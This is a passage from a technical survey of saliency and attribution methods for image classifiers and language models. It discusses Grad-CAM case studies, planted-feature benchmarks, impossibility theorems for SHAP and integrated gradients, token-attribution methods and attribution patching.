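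Shu suggests that the network decides from small distinctive parts, so a map can mark those parts and still overlap little with the animal's outline. Results from the pointing game support this. The brightest point of Shu's map fell on the bird in 88.8% of cases, compared with 54.4% for Score-CAM.

Some of the lead Shu's method has on deletion may come from the shape of its maps. The method scores single pixels, so deletion may scatter small gaps across the picture, whereas the three CAM methods enlarge a coarse grid, so deletion may remove a connected area. The leaf network suggests that scattered gaps can lower a prediction wherever they fall. That wouldn't easily explain the lead on insertion, where connected regions probably have the advantage. Smoothing Shu's maps to the resolution of the CAM grid and repeating both tests would show how much of the lead depends on fine detail.

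## Using maps to find out which features a model relies on

People often draw saliency maps to find a fault they don't yet know about, such as a network's reliance on a source tag to recognise horses. For example, in the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues retrained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the 250 most relevant pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the same search engine, but its accuracy at test time was only 82%.

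The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network also mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The researchers added female doctors and male nurses, kept the number of pictures per class the same, and retrained the network. The retrained network was 90% accurate on a more balanced test set, and in the published examples its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

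### What the maps showed and what the retraining showed

The maps suggested which part of the image the network used, but not what information it took from there. A map that highlights a face looks the same whether the network uses the person's sex, age or expression. The errors and the count of men and women suggested that it used sex. In pictures like the search results, a rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right about 85% of the time, so training would reward a network for learning it.

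The retraining supports this diagnosis, because changing the mix of men and women improved the network. It doesn't confirm the maps, because a balanced training set would have helped just as much if the first network had recognised women by their clothes or build instead of their faces. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. The paper describes only the second test set as "more balanced", and if the two sets differed, some of the eight percentage points may come from the choice of test pictures.

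Selvaraju and colleagues also used maps to argue that a network had not used part of an image. They asked several visual question-answering networks what a person in a photograph was hitting. One answered "tennis ball", and the researchers concluded from its map that it had based its answer on the context without using the ball. This is harder to establish than that a network did use an object, because a ball is small and a Grad-CAM map is coarse. Painting over the ball and asking again would be a better test.

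### Objects pasted into scenes

Nobody knew beforehand what the network relied on in either of these cases, so the cases can't show how often maps give the right answer. To measure that, researchers plant a feature in the training data and check whether the maps reveal it.

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every object appeared equally often in every scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. When the object was removed, the object classifier's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A correct map should therefore give the object a much higher score for the object classifier than for the scene classifier.

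They also trained ten scene classifiers. The first was trained on pictures with dogs in one scene class, the second on pictures with dogs in two, and so on up to all ten. Every picture of a bamboo forest had a dog in it. If no other scene has a dog, a network can recognise bamboo forests by the dog alone, but if every scene has one, the dog doesn't help. The table shows how accurately four of these networks recognised bamboo forests.

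| Scene classes with a dog | Accuracy with the dog | Accuracy without the dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 97% | 78% |
| 5 of 10 | 96% | 78% |
| 7 of 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 of 10 | 95% | 93% |

Yang and Kim compared seven methods on three tests:

1. **Two networks, one image.** They averaged each map over the object's pixels and subtracted the scene classifier's average from the object classifier's. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of any saliency method. Only TCAV, which scores a whole concept such as "dog" instead of parts of an image, did better.
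2. **One network, with and without the object.** In the scene classifier, the pasted object should score lower than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient satisfied this most often, while random regions satisfied it about half the time.
3. **An object with no effect.** They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it to a scene left all the class scores almost unchanged. Most methods still gave that region a much higher score in over 80% of images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions.

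Grad-CAM's scores for the dog also closely followed the loss of accuracy across the ten scene classifiers. Guided backpropagation showed the dog's edges in all ten, whether or not the dog mattered. Multiplying by the input probably explains some of the failures in the third test.

These are among the best results for Grad-CAM in any test with a known answer, but they come from favourable conditions. A ResNet-50 has a pooling head, so the results are little evidence of how well Grad-CAM works on VGG-16 or other networks for which averaging the gradients causes errors. The agreement across the ten classifiers is also less impressive than it sounds, because a method only had to separate the first six networks, where removing the dog caused a drop of 14 to 21 percentage points, from the last four, where it caused almost none. A map with the same value everywhere would pass the third test on every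 image, so passing it is informative only for a method that also does well on the first.

Yang and Kim regard their tests as an easy first check. They reason that a method that fails them will probably fail on harder cases too, but they don't claim that a method that passes will work on ordinary photographs.

### Making sure that the network uses the planted feature

A planted feature is the correct answer to check a saliency map against only if the network relies on it, and the network may use other evidence instead. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and treated the background as the correct answer because a network could classify the pictures by background alone. Zhou, Booth and colleagues trained a network on the same data in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021).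 They found that it was accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together, so a map that highlighted the dog could have been correct.

They also object that Yang and Kim measured the dog's importance on unfamiliar pictures, since the networks never saw a bamboo forest without a dog in training.

Their own design removes the competing evidence by making the original labels useless:

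1. Take photographs of two bird species that are hard to tell apart.
2. Give each photograph a new label, "positive" or "negative", by tossing a coin.
3. Alter part of every positive photograph and leave the negative ones as they are.
4. Train a network to predict the new labels.

The species no longer predicts the label, so a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of only 50%. If it reaches 95% on new photographs, it must be using the alteration. More generally, if each photograph keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one, a network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger.

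The five alterations were blurring the outer part of the picture, dimming the centre, shifting the colours in a stripe, adding random pixels to a stripe, and printing a watermark at a random place inside a rectangle. The correct region includes every pixel that the alteration could have changed, even in unaltered pictures, because a network can use the absence of a watermark as evidence. For example, if positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network could check only the top edge. The correct map for a negative picture would then highlight an empty strip at the top.

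### How much of the map fell in the right place

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, 70% of which were more than 95% accurate. For each of these, they computed the share of the map's total score, ignoring signs, that fell inside the correct region. This share should have been close to 100%. They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none consistently came close. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. A map with the same value everywhere would have scored 40%.

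A target of 100% is probably too strict, for three reasons. First, low scores add up over a large area. If the correct region covers 10% of the image and its pixels score 5 on average, while all other pixels score 1, the region gets only 36% of the total, even though anyone looking at the map would notice it. Second, each value in a ResNet-34's last feature maps corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, so a Grad-CAM map extends past the edges of a narrow stripe. Third, pixels outside the region can affect the output without containing any information about the label. For example, a network might detect a blurred border by comparing it with the sharp centre, so changing the centre would change its output.

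The researchers also computed the maps at earlier stages of training. As a network's accuracy rises above 50%, it must be relying more on the alteration, so the altered region's share of the map should rise too. The share rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. For the other combinations of method and alteration, the trend was very slight or erratic, which none of the reasons above easily explains.

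The tests also varied how visible the alteration was, for instance by changing the size of the watermark's letters. SHAP found large watermarks more reliably than small ones, and the other methods showed no consistent trend. This makes SHAP less useful in practice, since people can often see a large watermark without a map. The maps also tended to detect a watermark's presence better than its absence, so they could mislead people about why a network gave a negative answer.

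In a last test, the researchers kept more of the original labels, so that the bird species predicted the label again. A network can then rely less on the alteration, and the altered region's share of the map may fall. They compared the maps with the range that Shapley values allow, which gives the region at least 90% of the total when 60% of the labels are original and at least 50% when all of them are. SHAP is designed to approximate Shapley values, but it showed the expected decrease only for watermarks.

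Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before relying on a map. Testers train a network of the same design on data with a planted feature similar to the one they are concerned about, confirm that the network uses the planted feature, and check that the chosen method highlights it. This requires one extra round of training. If the method misses a planted watermark, a map of the real network that highlights no watermark is not evidence that the network ignores watermarks.

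### Features that nobody knows to look for

In these tests, the researchers knew which region to examine, but someone inspecting a real network usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks that verifiably relied on a planted feature and asked whether explanations would reveal it to a user who didn't know what it was. They tested saliency maps, concept-based explanations, and explanations that rank training examples by their influence. All three were ineffective, especially when the feature was hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background.

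A map that only marks places can't show which property of a place the network uses. If a network relies on background blur, even a perfect map would only highlight the background, and a user could conclude that the network recognises birds by trees or sky. In the doctor and nurse case, the map was useful because people already know that pictures of these jobs are often skewed by sex, so a highlighted face immediately suggested counting the men and women in the pictures.

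Adebayo and colleagues also found that saliency maps sometimes indicated that a network depended on a planted feature when it didn't. This agrees with the earlier result in which Grad-CAM maps highlighted animals at the bottom of the image, even though the network could not use that region. Such false alarms may lead someone to discard a sound network or spend time cleaning data that caused no problem.

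*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown features of this kind, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do so. But both studies compare explanations of networks that rely on the planted feature with those of networks that don't. Checking a single network is harder because there is no clean version to compare it with.

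### A proof that some attributions can't answer the question

Better methods may not solve this problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients, two of the most widely used methods, can do no better than guessing on some common questions about a model.

The questions are about how the output changes when one feature changes within a limited range around its current value. A person refused a loan may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. A hospital may want to know whether changing the pixels of a watermark would change a diagnosis.

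The theorem applies to every method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference in output between input and baseline (an average, if the baseline consists of many inputs).
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

"Linear" here describes the method and not the model. When a model is a sum of separate functions f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the two properties together leave only one possible score for feature j:

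score of j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

This score compares the feature's current value with baseline values that may be far from it, and doesn't depend on whether fⱼ is rising or falling near xⱼ. The table shows four single-input models at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, so the score is f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Change in output if x rises to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
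| Slope of 1 throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Slope of 3 up to x = 0.5, then −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Slope of 2 up to x = 0.5, then flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falls from 5 to 0.8 at x = 0.8, then slope of 1 | 5 | 1 | −4 | +0.2 |

The first three models have the same score, but raising x increases the first model's output, reduces the second's and doesn't change the third's. The first and last models are identical for x between 0.8 and 1.2, yet their scores have opposite signs. So a positive score doesn't show that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero wouldn't show that the feature has no effect.

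The proof generalises this construction. Whatever the function does near the present value, one can bend it outside the range of interest until the method returns any desired score. The bends can be piecewise linear, so a ReLU network of moderate size can reproduce them exactly. Two models can therefore have the same score even if they differ in exactly the way the user wants to detect.

### What the theorem covers

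Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test with two possible answers, such as "raising the feature raises the output" and "it does not". The user sees only the scores. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the second kind of model, and specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first kind, each for the least favourable model of its kind. For any complete and linear method,

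specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 and always giving the same answer scores 0 + 1, so both reach this limit without examining the model.

The theorem has three conditions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of interest, as an all-black image usually does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition. Linear models don't, and their attributions reveal how the output changes.

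The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not both complete and linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can even be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the changes are small enough. The theorem also doesn't cover Grad-CAM, because its ReLU and averaging generally prevent its values from adding up to the change in the output, but this doesn't guarantee that Grad-CAM works.

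This worst-case theorem shows that misleading models exist, not that training tends to produce them. To see how common the problem is, Bilodeau and colleagues first examined a simple family of models, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve. For certain baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at x = 1 in a quarter to a half of these models.

They then trained networks on five tables of data and three sets of small images. For the first question, they checked whether raising a feature by up to 10% of its range gave a higher average output than lowering it by as much. For the second, they checked whether changing the feature had an unusually large effect on the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tables, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much more accurate. On the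 images, all five methods were about as accurate as guessing.

The image result may not apply to how people usually read heatmaps, because each feature was a single pixel and people look at regions containing thousands of pixels. Scores for a region could be more reliable than scores for its pixels, although the planted-feature tests give little reason to assume so. The results for tables are more directly relevant to practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

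### Running the model on the question itself

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to define the question precisely and then run the model many times. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a given range, one draws n values at random from that range, runs the model on each, and reports an effect if the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount ε. If the feature has no effect, this test never gives a false alarm. If the feature can change the output by at least ε, the probability of detecting it is

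1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 runs detect the effect with a probability of 90%. The same information about L would not rescue SHAP or integrated gradients, because one can build the misleading models without exceeding such a limit.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, each changing by up to 5%, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a 1% change in the output with a probability of over 90%, if L is 1. This is feasible for one suspected watermark but not for a whole image. A map can still help by suggesting which region to test, but the model may also rely on regions that the map doesn't highlight.

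Testing a single suspected feature takes far fewer runs. Zhou and colleagues point out that people can compare the model's predictions for pairs of images with and without the feature. They imagine a cancer centre that stamps the time on its X-rays, while a general hospital with fewer cancer cases does not. Erasing the stamp from the centre's images and adding it to the hospital's would take one extra run per image, and the number of changed diagnoses would show how much the model relies on the stamp. For the doctor and nurse classifier, each pair would show the same person in the same coat, edited to look like a man in one image and a woman in the other.

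## Scoring the words of a text

Researchers can test whether a word matters by deleting it and running the model again. Text is already divided into words, so deleting one is easier than erasing a time stamp from an X-ray. But the shortened text may mean something different, and a language model usually produces a whole answer instead of one class score. Both problems affect saliency methods for text and the tests that researchers use to compare them.

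### From embeddings to word scores

A gradient method scores every number in a token's embedding, and there are several ways to combine these scores into one for the word. Suppose a word has the embedding (2, −1) and adds 0.5 times the first number plus 3 times the second to the output.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | √(0.5² + 3²) | 3.04 |
| Gradient times embedding, added up | 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × 3 | −2 |
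| Gradient times embedding, norm of the products | √(1² + (−3)²) | 3.16 |
| Integrated gradients from a zero embedding | (2 − 0) × 0.5 + (−1 − 0) × 3 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients from a token at (1, 1) | (2 − 1) × 0.5 + (−1 − 1) × 3 | −5.5 |

The gradient norm measures how strongly the output can respond to a small change in a word's embedding. It is never negative, so it can't show whether the word supports the answer or counts against it. Gradient times input multiplies each component of the gradient by the matching component of the embedding. Adding up these products keeps the sign, but taking their norm loses it. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the norm, so "gradient times input" can mean different things in different papers.

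In this linear example, the last two scores equal the effect of replacing the embedding with the baseline. Real models are not linear, so integrated gradients depends on how the model responds to points between two embeddings, and these points don't correspond to any word. A zero embedding isn't a word either. A padding token, the filler that software adds to make texts equally long, is in the vocabulary but rarely appears in the middle of a sentence. Liu and colleagues avoid using start-of-text or end-of-text tokens as fillers, because these can become attention sinks, which attract a lot of attention regardless of the text. They suspect that attention sinks also distort integrated gradients near the zero baseline.

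Two other methods need no gradient. One uses the attention weights, which give the share a position draws from each token before it. The other, leave-one-out deletion, removes each word in turn and records the change in the output.

### What changes when a word is deleted

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, discuss a negative film review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Deleting "little" leaves "very positive", so the output may change because the text now makes the opposite claim. Deleting "positive" instead leaves the phrase unfinished. Either deletion moves all later tokens forward one position, which may also change the output.

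Setting a word's embedding to zero keeps the other words in position but gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data. Replacing the word with another can keep the grammar intact, but the effect then depends on the replacement. For example, "very little negative" and "very little new" would probably give different results.

Tokens can be smaller than words. Some models split "Passage" into "Pass" and "age", and deleting only the second token leaves a different word. Signed scores can be summed over a word's tokens, but gradient norms can't, because opposing effects would add up instead of cancelling.

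### An answer has many outputs

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token has its own saliency map. To explain the whole answer, one can use its log probability, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the preceding tokens of the answer. Suppose the answer is "It was launched in 1997", and deleting the date from the prompt lowers the log probability of "1997" by 5 but barely changes that of any other token. The date then gets a score of about 5 for the whole answer, although it has almost no effect on most of the words.

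A word in the prompt may influence how the model begins its answer, and that beginning then affects the rest. Because this calculation holds the answer fixed, it credits the word only for the beginning. Letting the model write a new answer would include the later effects, but the two answers could differ in length and wording, so there would be no single probability to compare.

### The dispute over attention

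Transformers already compute attention weights when they make a prediction, and for a time many researchers read these weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights often correlate only weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can give similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*, arguing that whether attention explains a prediction depends on how one defines explanation and tests for it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues summarise the exchange in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026).

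Neither finding settles the question, because the other measures disagree with each other and several words can carry the same information. A better reason for caution is that an attention layer multiplies each weight by a list of numbers computed from the token, called its value vector. A word with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1 contributes only 0.09 to the result, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5.

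Newer results on attention also seem to conflict. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) removed one sentence at a time from yes-or-no questions and recorded the change in the model's log-odds, the log probability of one answer minus that of the other. Attention weights were very similar across models, with a median r² (squared correlation) of 0.904 between pairs of open models. But one model's attention weights hardly predicted how removing sentences changed another model's log-odds, with a median r² of 0.005.

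That second figure probably makes attention look worse than it is, because attention weights are never negative but the effects can be. Suppose four sentences have attention weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and removing them changes the log-odds by 3, −3, 1 and −1. The correlation is zero, even though the two sentences with the largest effects have the highest weights. Comparing the weights with the absolute size of the effects would be a fairer test.

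Attention did well in Huang and Chan's deletion test, which uses only the order of the scores. They removed words 5% at a time and recorded how often the model's classification flipped, so a higher score is better. For the language model Mistral-7B, attention had the best average, 0.302, compared with 0.238 for random scores. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was close behind the best methods. Attention weights can therefore help find influential words, but they don't show the direction of the influence.

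### Planted words

Planting a word with a known effect avoids having to choose among such measures. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues inserted artificial words into text-classification data so that these words determined the label. They then trained BERT and LSTM networks on the data and checked whether saliency methods ranked the planted words at the top. Some of the most popular methods, in their usual settings, did poorly even on the simplest planted words. The researchers recommend repeating the test for every new combination of task and model, much like the "dry run" that Zhou and colleagues recommend for images.

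A planted word is also easier to score than a planted watermark, because it occupies known tokens and has no blurred edge. Even so, newer comparisons of saliency methods for language models rely mostly on removing words.

### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, applies Grad-CAM's idea of channel weights to decoder-only language models, which generate text from left to right and let each position use only earlier ones. In an attention layer, every token has a value vector and a key, and the position doing the reading has a query. The more similar the query is to a token's key, the more attention that token gets. Grad-ELLM works as follows:

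1. Choose one generated token and take its score before conversion to a probability.
2. In one layer, take the attention output at the position that predicts this token. The output is a weighted sum of the earlier tokens' value vectors.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to each number in that output. These gradients are the channel weights.
4. Give each input token a token weight by rescaling the similarities between query and keys to run from 0 to 1.
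5. Multiply each token's value vector by the channel weights, add up the products, multiply the sum by the token weight, and replace negative results with zero.
6. Add up the scores over the chosen layers and rescale them.

In Grad-ELLM, the value vectors take the place of Grad-CAM's feature maps. Grad-CAM has to average gradients over positions, but Grad-ELLM doesn't, because it takes the gradient at a single position where the layer has already combined the tokens.

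Step 4 introduces a different error. The model converts similarities to attention weights with an exponential function, which exaggerates differences. If three similarities are 10, 8 and 0 after the model's usual scaling, the attention weights are about 0.88, 0.12 and almost 0, while Grad-ELLM uses 1, 0.8 and 0. Grad-ELLM therefore counts the second token 80% as much as the first, although the layer gave it only 14% as much weight. Huang and Chan made this change to get less concentrated maps, but in the deletion test on Llama-3.1-8B, the version with the real attention weights did better (0.284 against 0.269).

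As with Grad-CAM on vision transformers, a high score for one token can also reflect evidence that attention has brought in from another.

Its main advantage is speed. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored the words of a film review in 0.32 seconds, about the same time as reading off the attention weights. Integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds, and Value Zeroing, which blanks out one token at a time, took 45.2 seconds.

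### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM with a measure that avoids a hard cut-off between important and unimportant words. The version from earlier work keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the others to zero. If the output then stays close to the original, the scores do well on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output moves when words with higher scores are more likely to be removed.

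A method can do well on sufficiency by giving every word a high score. On film reviews, random scores kept an expected 80 words, while most gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, higher than any established method in the comparison, even though they contain no information about the model.

The correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that they average a fixed value. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 for two words average 0.45. Their square roots, 0.9 and 0.3, average 0.6 and keep the same order. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text, and the final result is the area under the curve as that share goes from 5% to 95%. The table gives averages over five datasets for the largest model tested, Llama-3.1-70B. Higher is better in both columns.

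| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient norm | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency, but integrated gradients and gradient times input did slightly worse than random on comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM scored best on comprehensiveness, only just ahead of plain attention.

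Grad-ELLM also had the best average comprehensiveness on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On one of the two models, it led by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, its lead came entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, without which it would have been fourth. Huang and Chan designed both the method and the measure. They used results on that measure to choose how many layers to add up for each model and dataset, while most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

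Huang and Chan found that, for all the methods they tested, the scores beat random ones only when more than about half of the text was kept. They don't know whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need more context to do the task.

### Scores that ignore the predicted word

Liu and colleagues compared methods that explain the score of one chosen word with two that don't use that word. The Temperature Scope measures how strongly each input token affects the norm of the model's final vector, which controls how confident the prediction is. The Fisher Scope measures how strongly each token moves that vector in the direction that would change the whole probability distribution the most. Both need only one backward pass. Their third method, the Semantic Scope, is another name for the gradient norm for the chosen word.

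They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log probability of the correct next word fell. The tests used 1,000 story passages whose last word is hard to guess without the full context, and 1,000 German sentences with English translations. The table summarises the fall for four cases, and higher numbers are better. The first three columns show results for replacement with zero embeddings, and the last for replacement with padding tokens.

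| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B, stories | Llama-3.2 3B, stories | Gemma-3 4B, translation | Gemma-3 4B, translation, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.71 | 0.69 | 1.34 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.72 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| Gradient norm | 1.68 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 0.42 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.86 | 1.17 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.77 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 0.46 |

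Across six models and both kinds of text, the better of the two new scores beat the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input by a statistically significant margin in 10 of 12 cases. The margins were small compared with the lead over random scores. The researchers were testing their own methods, and in each case they picked the best one using the same passages they tested it on. A user would have to choose a method in advance, and the Temperature Scope was the best method in the first column but the worst, apart from random scores, in the third.

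The clearest exception was translation with Gemma-3 4B, where integrated gradients did best. But its baseline was a zero embedding, which the test also used as its replacement value. Its lead disappeared when padding tokens were used instead.

Liu and colleagues suggest that scores can do so well without using the word they are tested on because the tokens that shift the whole distribution are also the ones that the likely words depend on. Another possibility is that replacing some tokens disrupts the model so much that any correct word becomes less likely. The test can't distinguish evidence for a word from this general disruption. Measuring the difference between the log probabilities of the correct word and a plausible alternative would help, because general disruption should lower both.

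For the same reason, scores that ignore the predicted word can't explain why the model predicted one word over another. In one example, the gradient norm linked the prediction "liberal" to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". Replacing "Columbia" with another university would show whether "Columbia" makes the model more likely to predict "liberal" over "conservative".

### Adding curvature and masking

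Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that gradients miss words where the output is locally flat. Their score for each input token multiplies a measure of attention flow towards the predicted token by the sum of two terms. One is the curvature of the log probability, or how quickly its gradient changes. The other is how much the model's predictions change when the input token is masked.

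Their example of a flat region, the function log(1 + eᶻ), doesn't support using curvature. At z = −10, the gradient and the curvature are both about 0.00005. Raising z to 0 increases the output by 0.69, but an estimate that uses both the gradient and the curvature predicts an increase of less than 0.003. Only the masking term could detect such an effect, because it changes the input.

HETA did far better than nine other methods in the researchers' own tests. On texts with distracting sentences, its comprehensiveness for the model GPT-J was 10.3, and no other method scored above 2.05. But these tests didn't keep the amount of retained text equal and had no random control. HETA also masks tokens to compute its scores, so a test that masks tokens is likely to favour it.

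Pramanik and colleagues also joined a piece of fiction to a science passage and asked a question about the science. They then subtracted the total score of important tokens in the fiction from the total in the science passage. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models. By the stated definition, the scores for each text add up to 1, so a method without negative scores, such as HETA, cannot exceed 1. The published figures must use some other scale.

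The abstract reports better agreement with human annotations, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 made those annotations. The annotations mark where the answer is in the text, so agreement with them doesn't show that the model used that part of the text.

### Averaging over possible words

Shilpika and colleagues avoid choosing a single replacement. Their score compares the probability of the answer given the original prompt with its average probability when one token could be anything in the vocabulary:

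score = log [P(answer | prompt) / Σ P(w | rest of prompt) × P(answer | prompt with w)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens w, each weighted by the model's probability for it in that position. This keeps the text at its original length and gives little weight to replacements that make no sense.

Averaging over possible words also gives low scores to words that are easy to guess. Suppose the model gives the original word a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. The answer has a probability of 0.6 with the original word and 0.2 with the alternative. The weighted average is 0.56, so the score is log(0.6/0.56), or about 0.07. Replacing the word with the alternative would lower the answer's log probability by 1.10. The score measures what the word adds to the rest of the prompt, so a low score doesn't mean that the word has no effect on the answer.

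The researchers compared their method with five others on six small models, using seven prompts they adapted from standard tests. They report that it outperformed or came close to the others in most cases. Seven prompts are too few to establish a general ranking. The method is also slow, because it tries every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a prompt of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that means two million altered prompts.

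In one of their examples, a score led to a useful experiment. Llama-3.2-1B gave a muddled answer to a prompt that began with the label "Passage". The second half of that word had a negative score, meaning that other tokens in its place would, on average, have made that answer more likely. The model's preferred alternative was "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a different, more coherent answer, and the nonsense label "Passentence" worked just as well.

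### Maps from one model don't explain another

A saliency map computed on an open model may not show which words influence a closed model, even if the two models give the same answers. Chlenski and colleagues compared how 11 models responded to the removal of 27,516 sentences and other segments from 3,270 prompts. The median r² between two models was 0.718 for their log-odds on the original prompts but 0.451 for the effects of removing a sentence. The highest agreement on the effects, 0.826, was between two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

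Part of this gap arises because models that answer correctly agree on the answer almost by definition. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, r² for the log-odds was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 among questions whose correct answer was "true" and 0.35 among those whose correct answer was "false". Both models' results can be correct even though a map from one is weak evidence about the other.

### When the text is short enough to test directly

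Sentence removal needs no access to a model's internals. Chlenski and colleagues could run it on closed models whose providers return log probabilities, though not on the Claude and GPT-5 families, which don't. For a text of a few dozen words, one can skip the saliency map and measure the effects directly:

1. **Fix the output.** Use the log probability of the answer minus that of a specific alternative, and keep the sign of every change.
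2. **Replace whole words, one at a time.** Try deletion, a neutral filler and two or three words that fit the sentence. If the results differ a lot, report the range.
3. **Read the altered sentences.** Set aside cases such as "very positive", where the change created a new claim.
4. **Test phrases and pairs.** If a review calls a film both "awful" and "terrible", removing either word alone may change nothing. A text of 30 words has 435 pairs, which is still feasible on a small model.
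5. **Compare with random words.** Replace randomly chosen groups of the same size to see how much the output changes from disruption alone.

For a longer text, one can remove whole sentences first, then test the words in the sentences whose removal changes the model's output. A gradient map can help choose which words to test, and attention weights can serve as a second check that takes little compute, but some low-scoring words are worth testing too.

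## Estimating interventions inside a language model from gradients

Gradients can also help researchers choose which internal parts of a language model to test. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel, and a block of simple units called neurons. Researchers test whether one of these parts affects an answer by replacing its activation (the number or list of numbers it produces) and running the rest of the model as usual. In activation patching, the replacement is the same part's activation on a second prompt.

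For example, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a prompt that gives a city as Barcelona and leaves its country blank. The second prompt is the same except that the city is Beijing. To test a neuron, one runs both prompts and stores its two activations. One then runs the Barcelona prompt again with the neuron set to its Beijing value and records how the log probability of "Spain" changes:

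effect = L(Barcelona prompt, neuron set to its Beijing value) − L(Barcelona prompt)

Here L is the chosen output. In this literature, an effect is the new output minus the original, so a negative effect in this section means that the output fell.

Every effect takes a separate run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, so testing them all is out of the question. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

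estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where a is the activation on the first prompt and a′ the activation on the second. If the activation is a list of numbers, one multiplies each difference by its own gradient and adds up the products. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many parts the model has.

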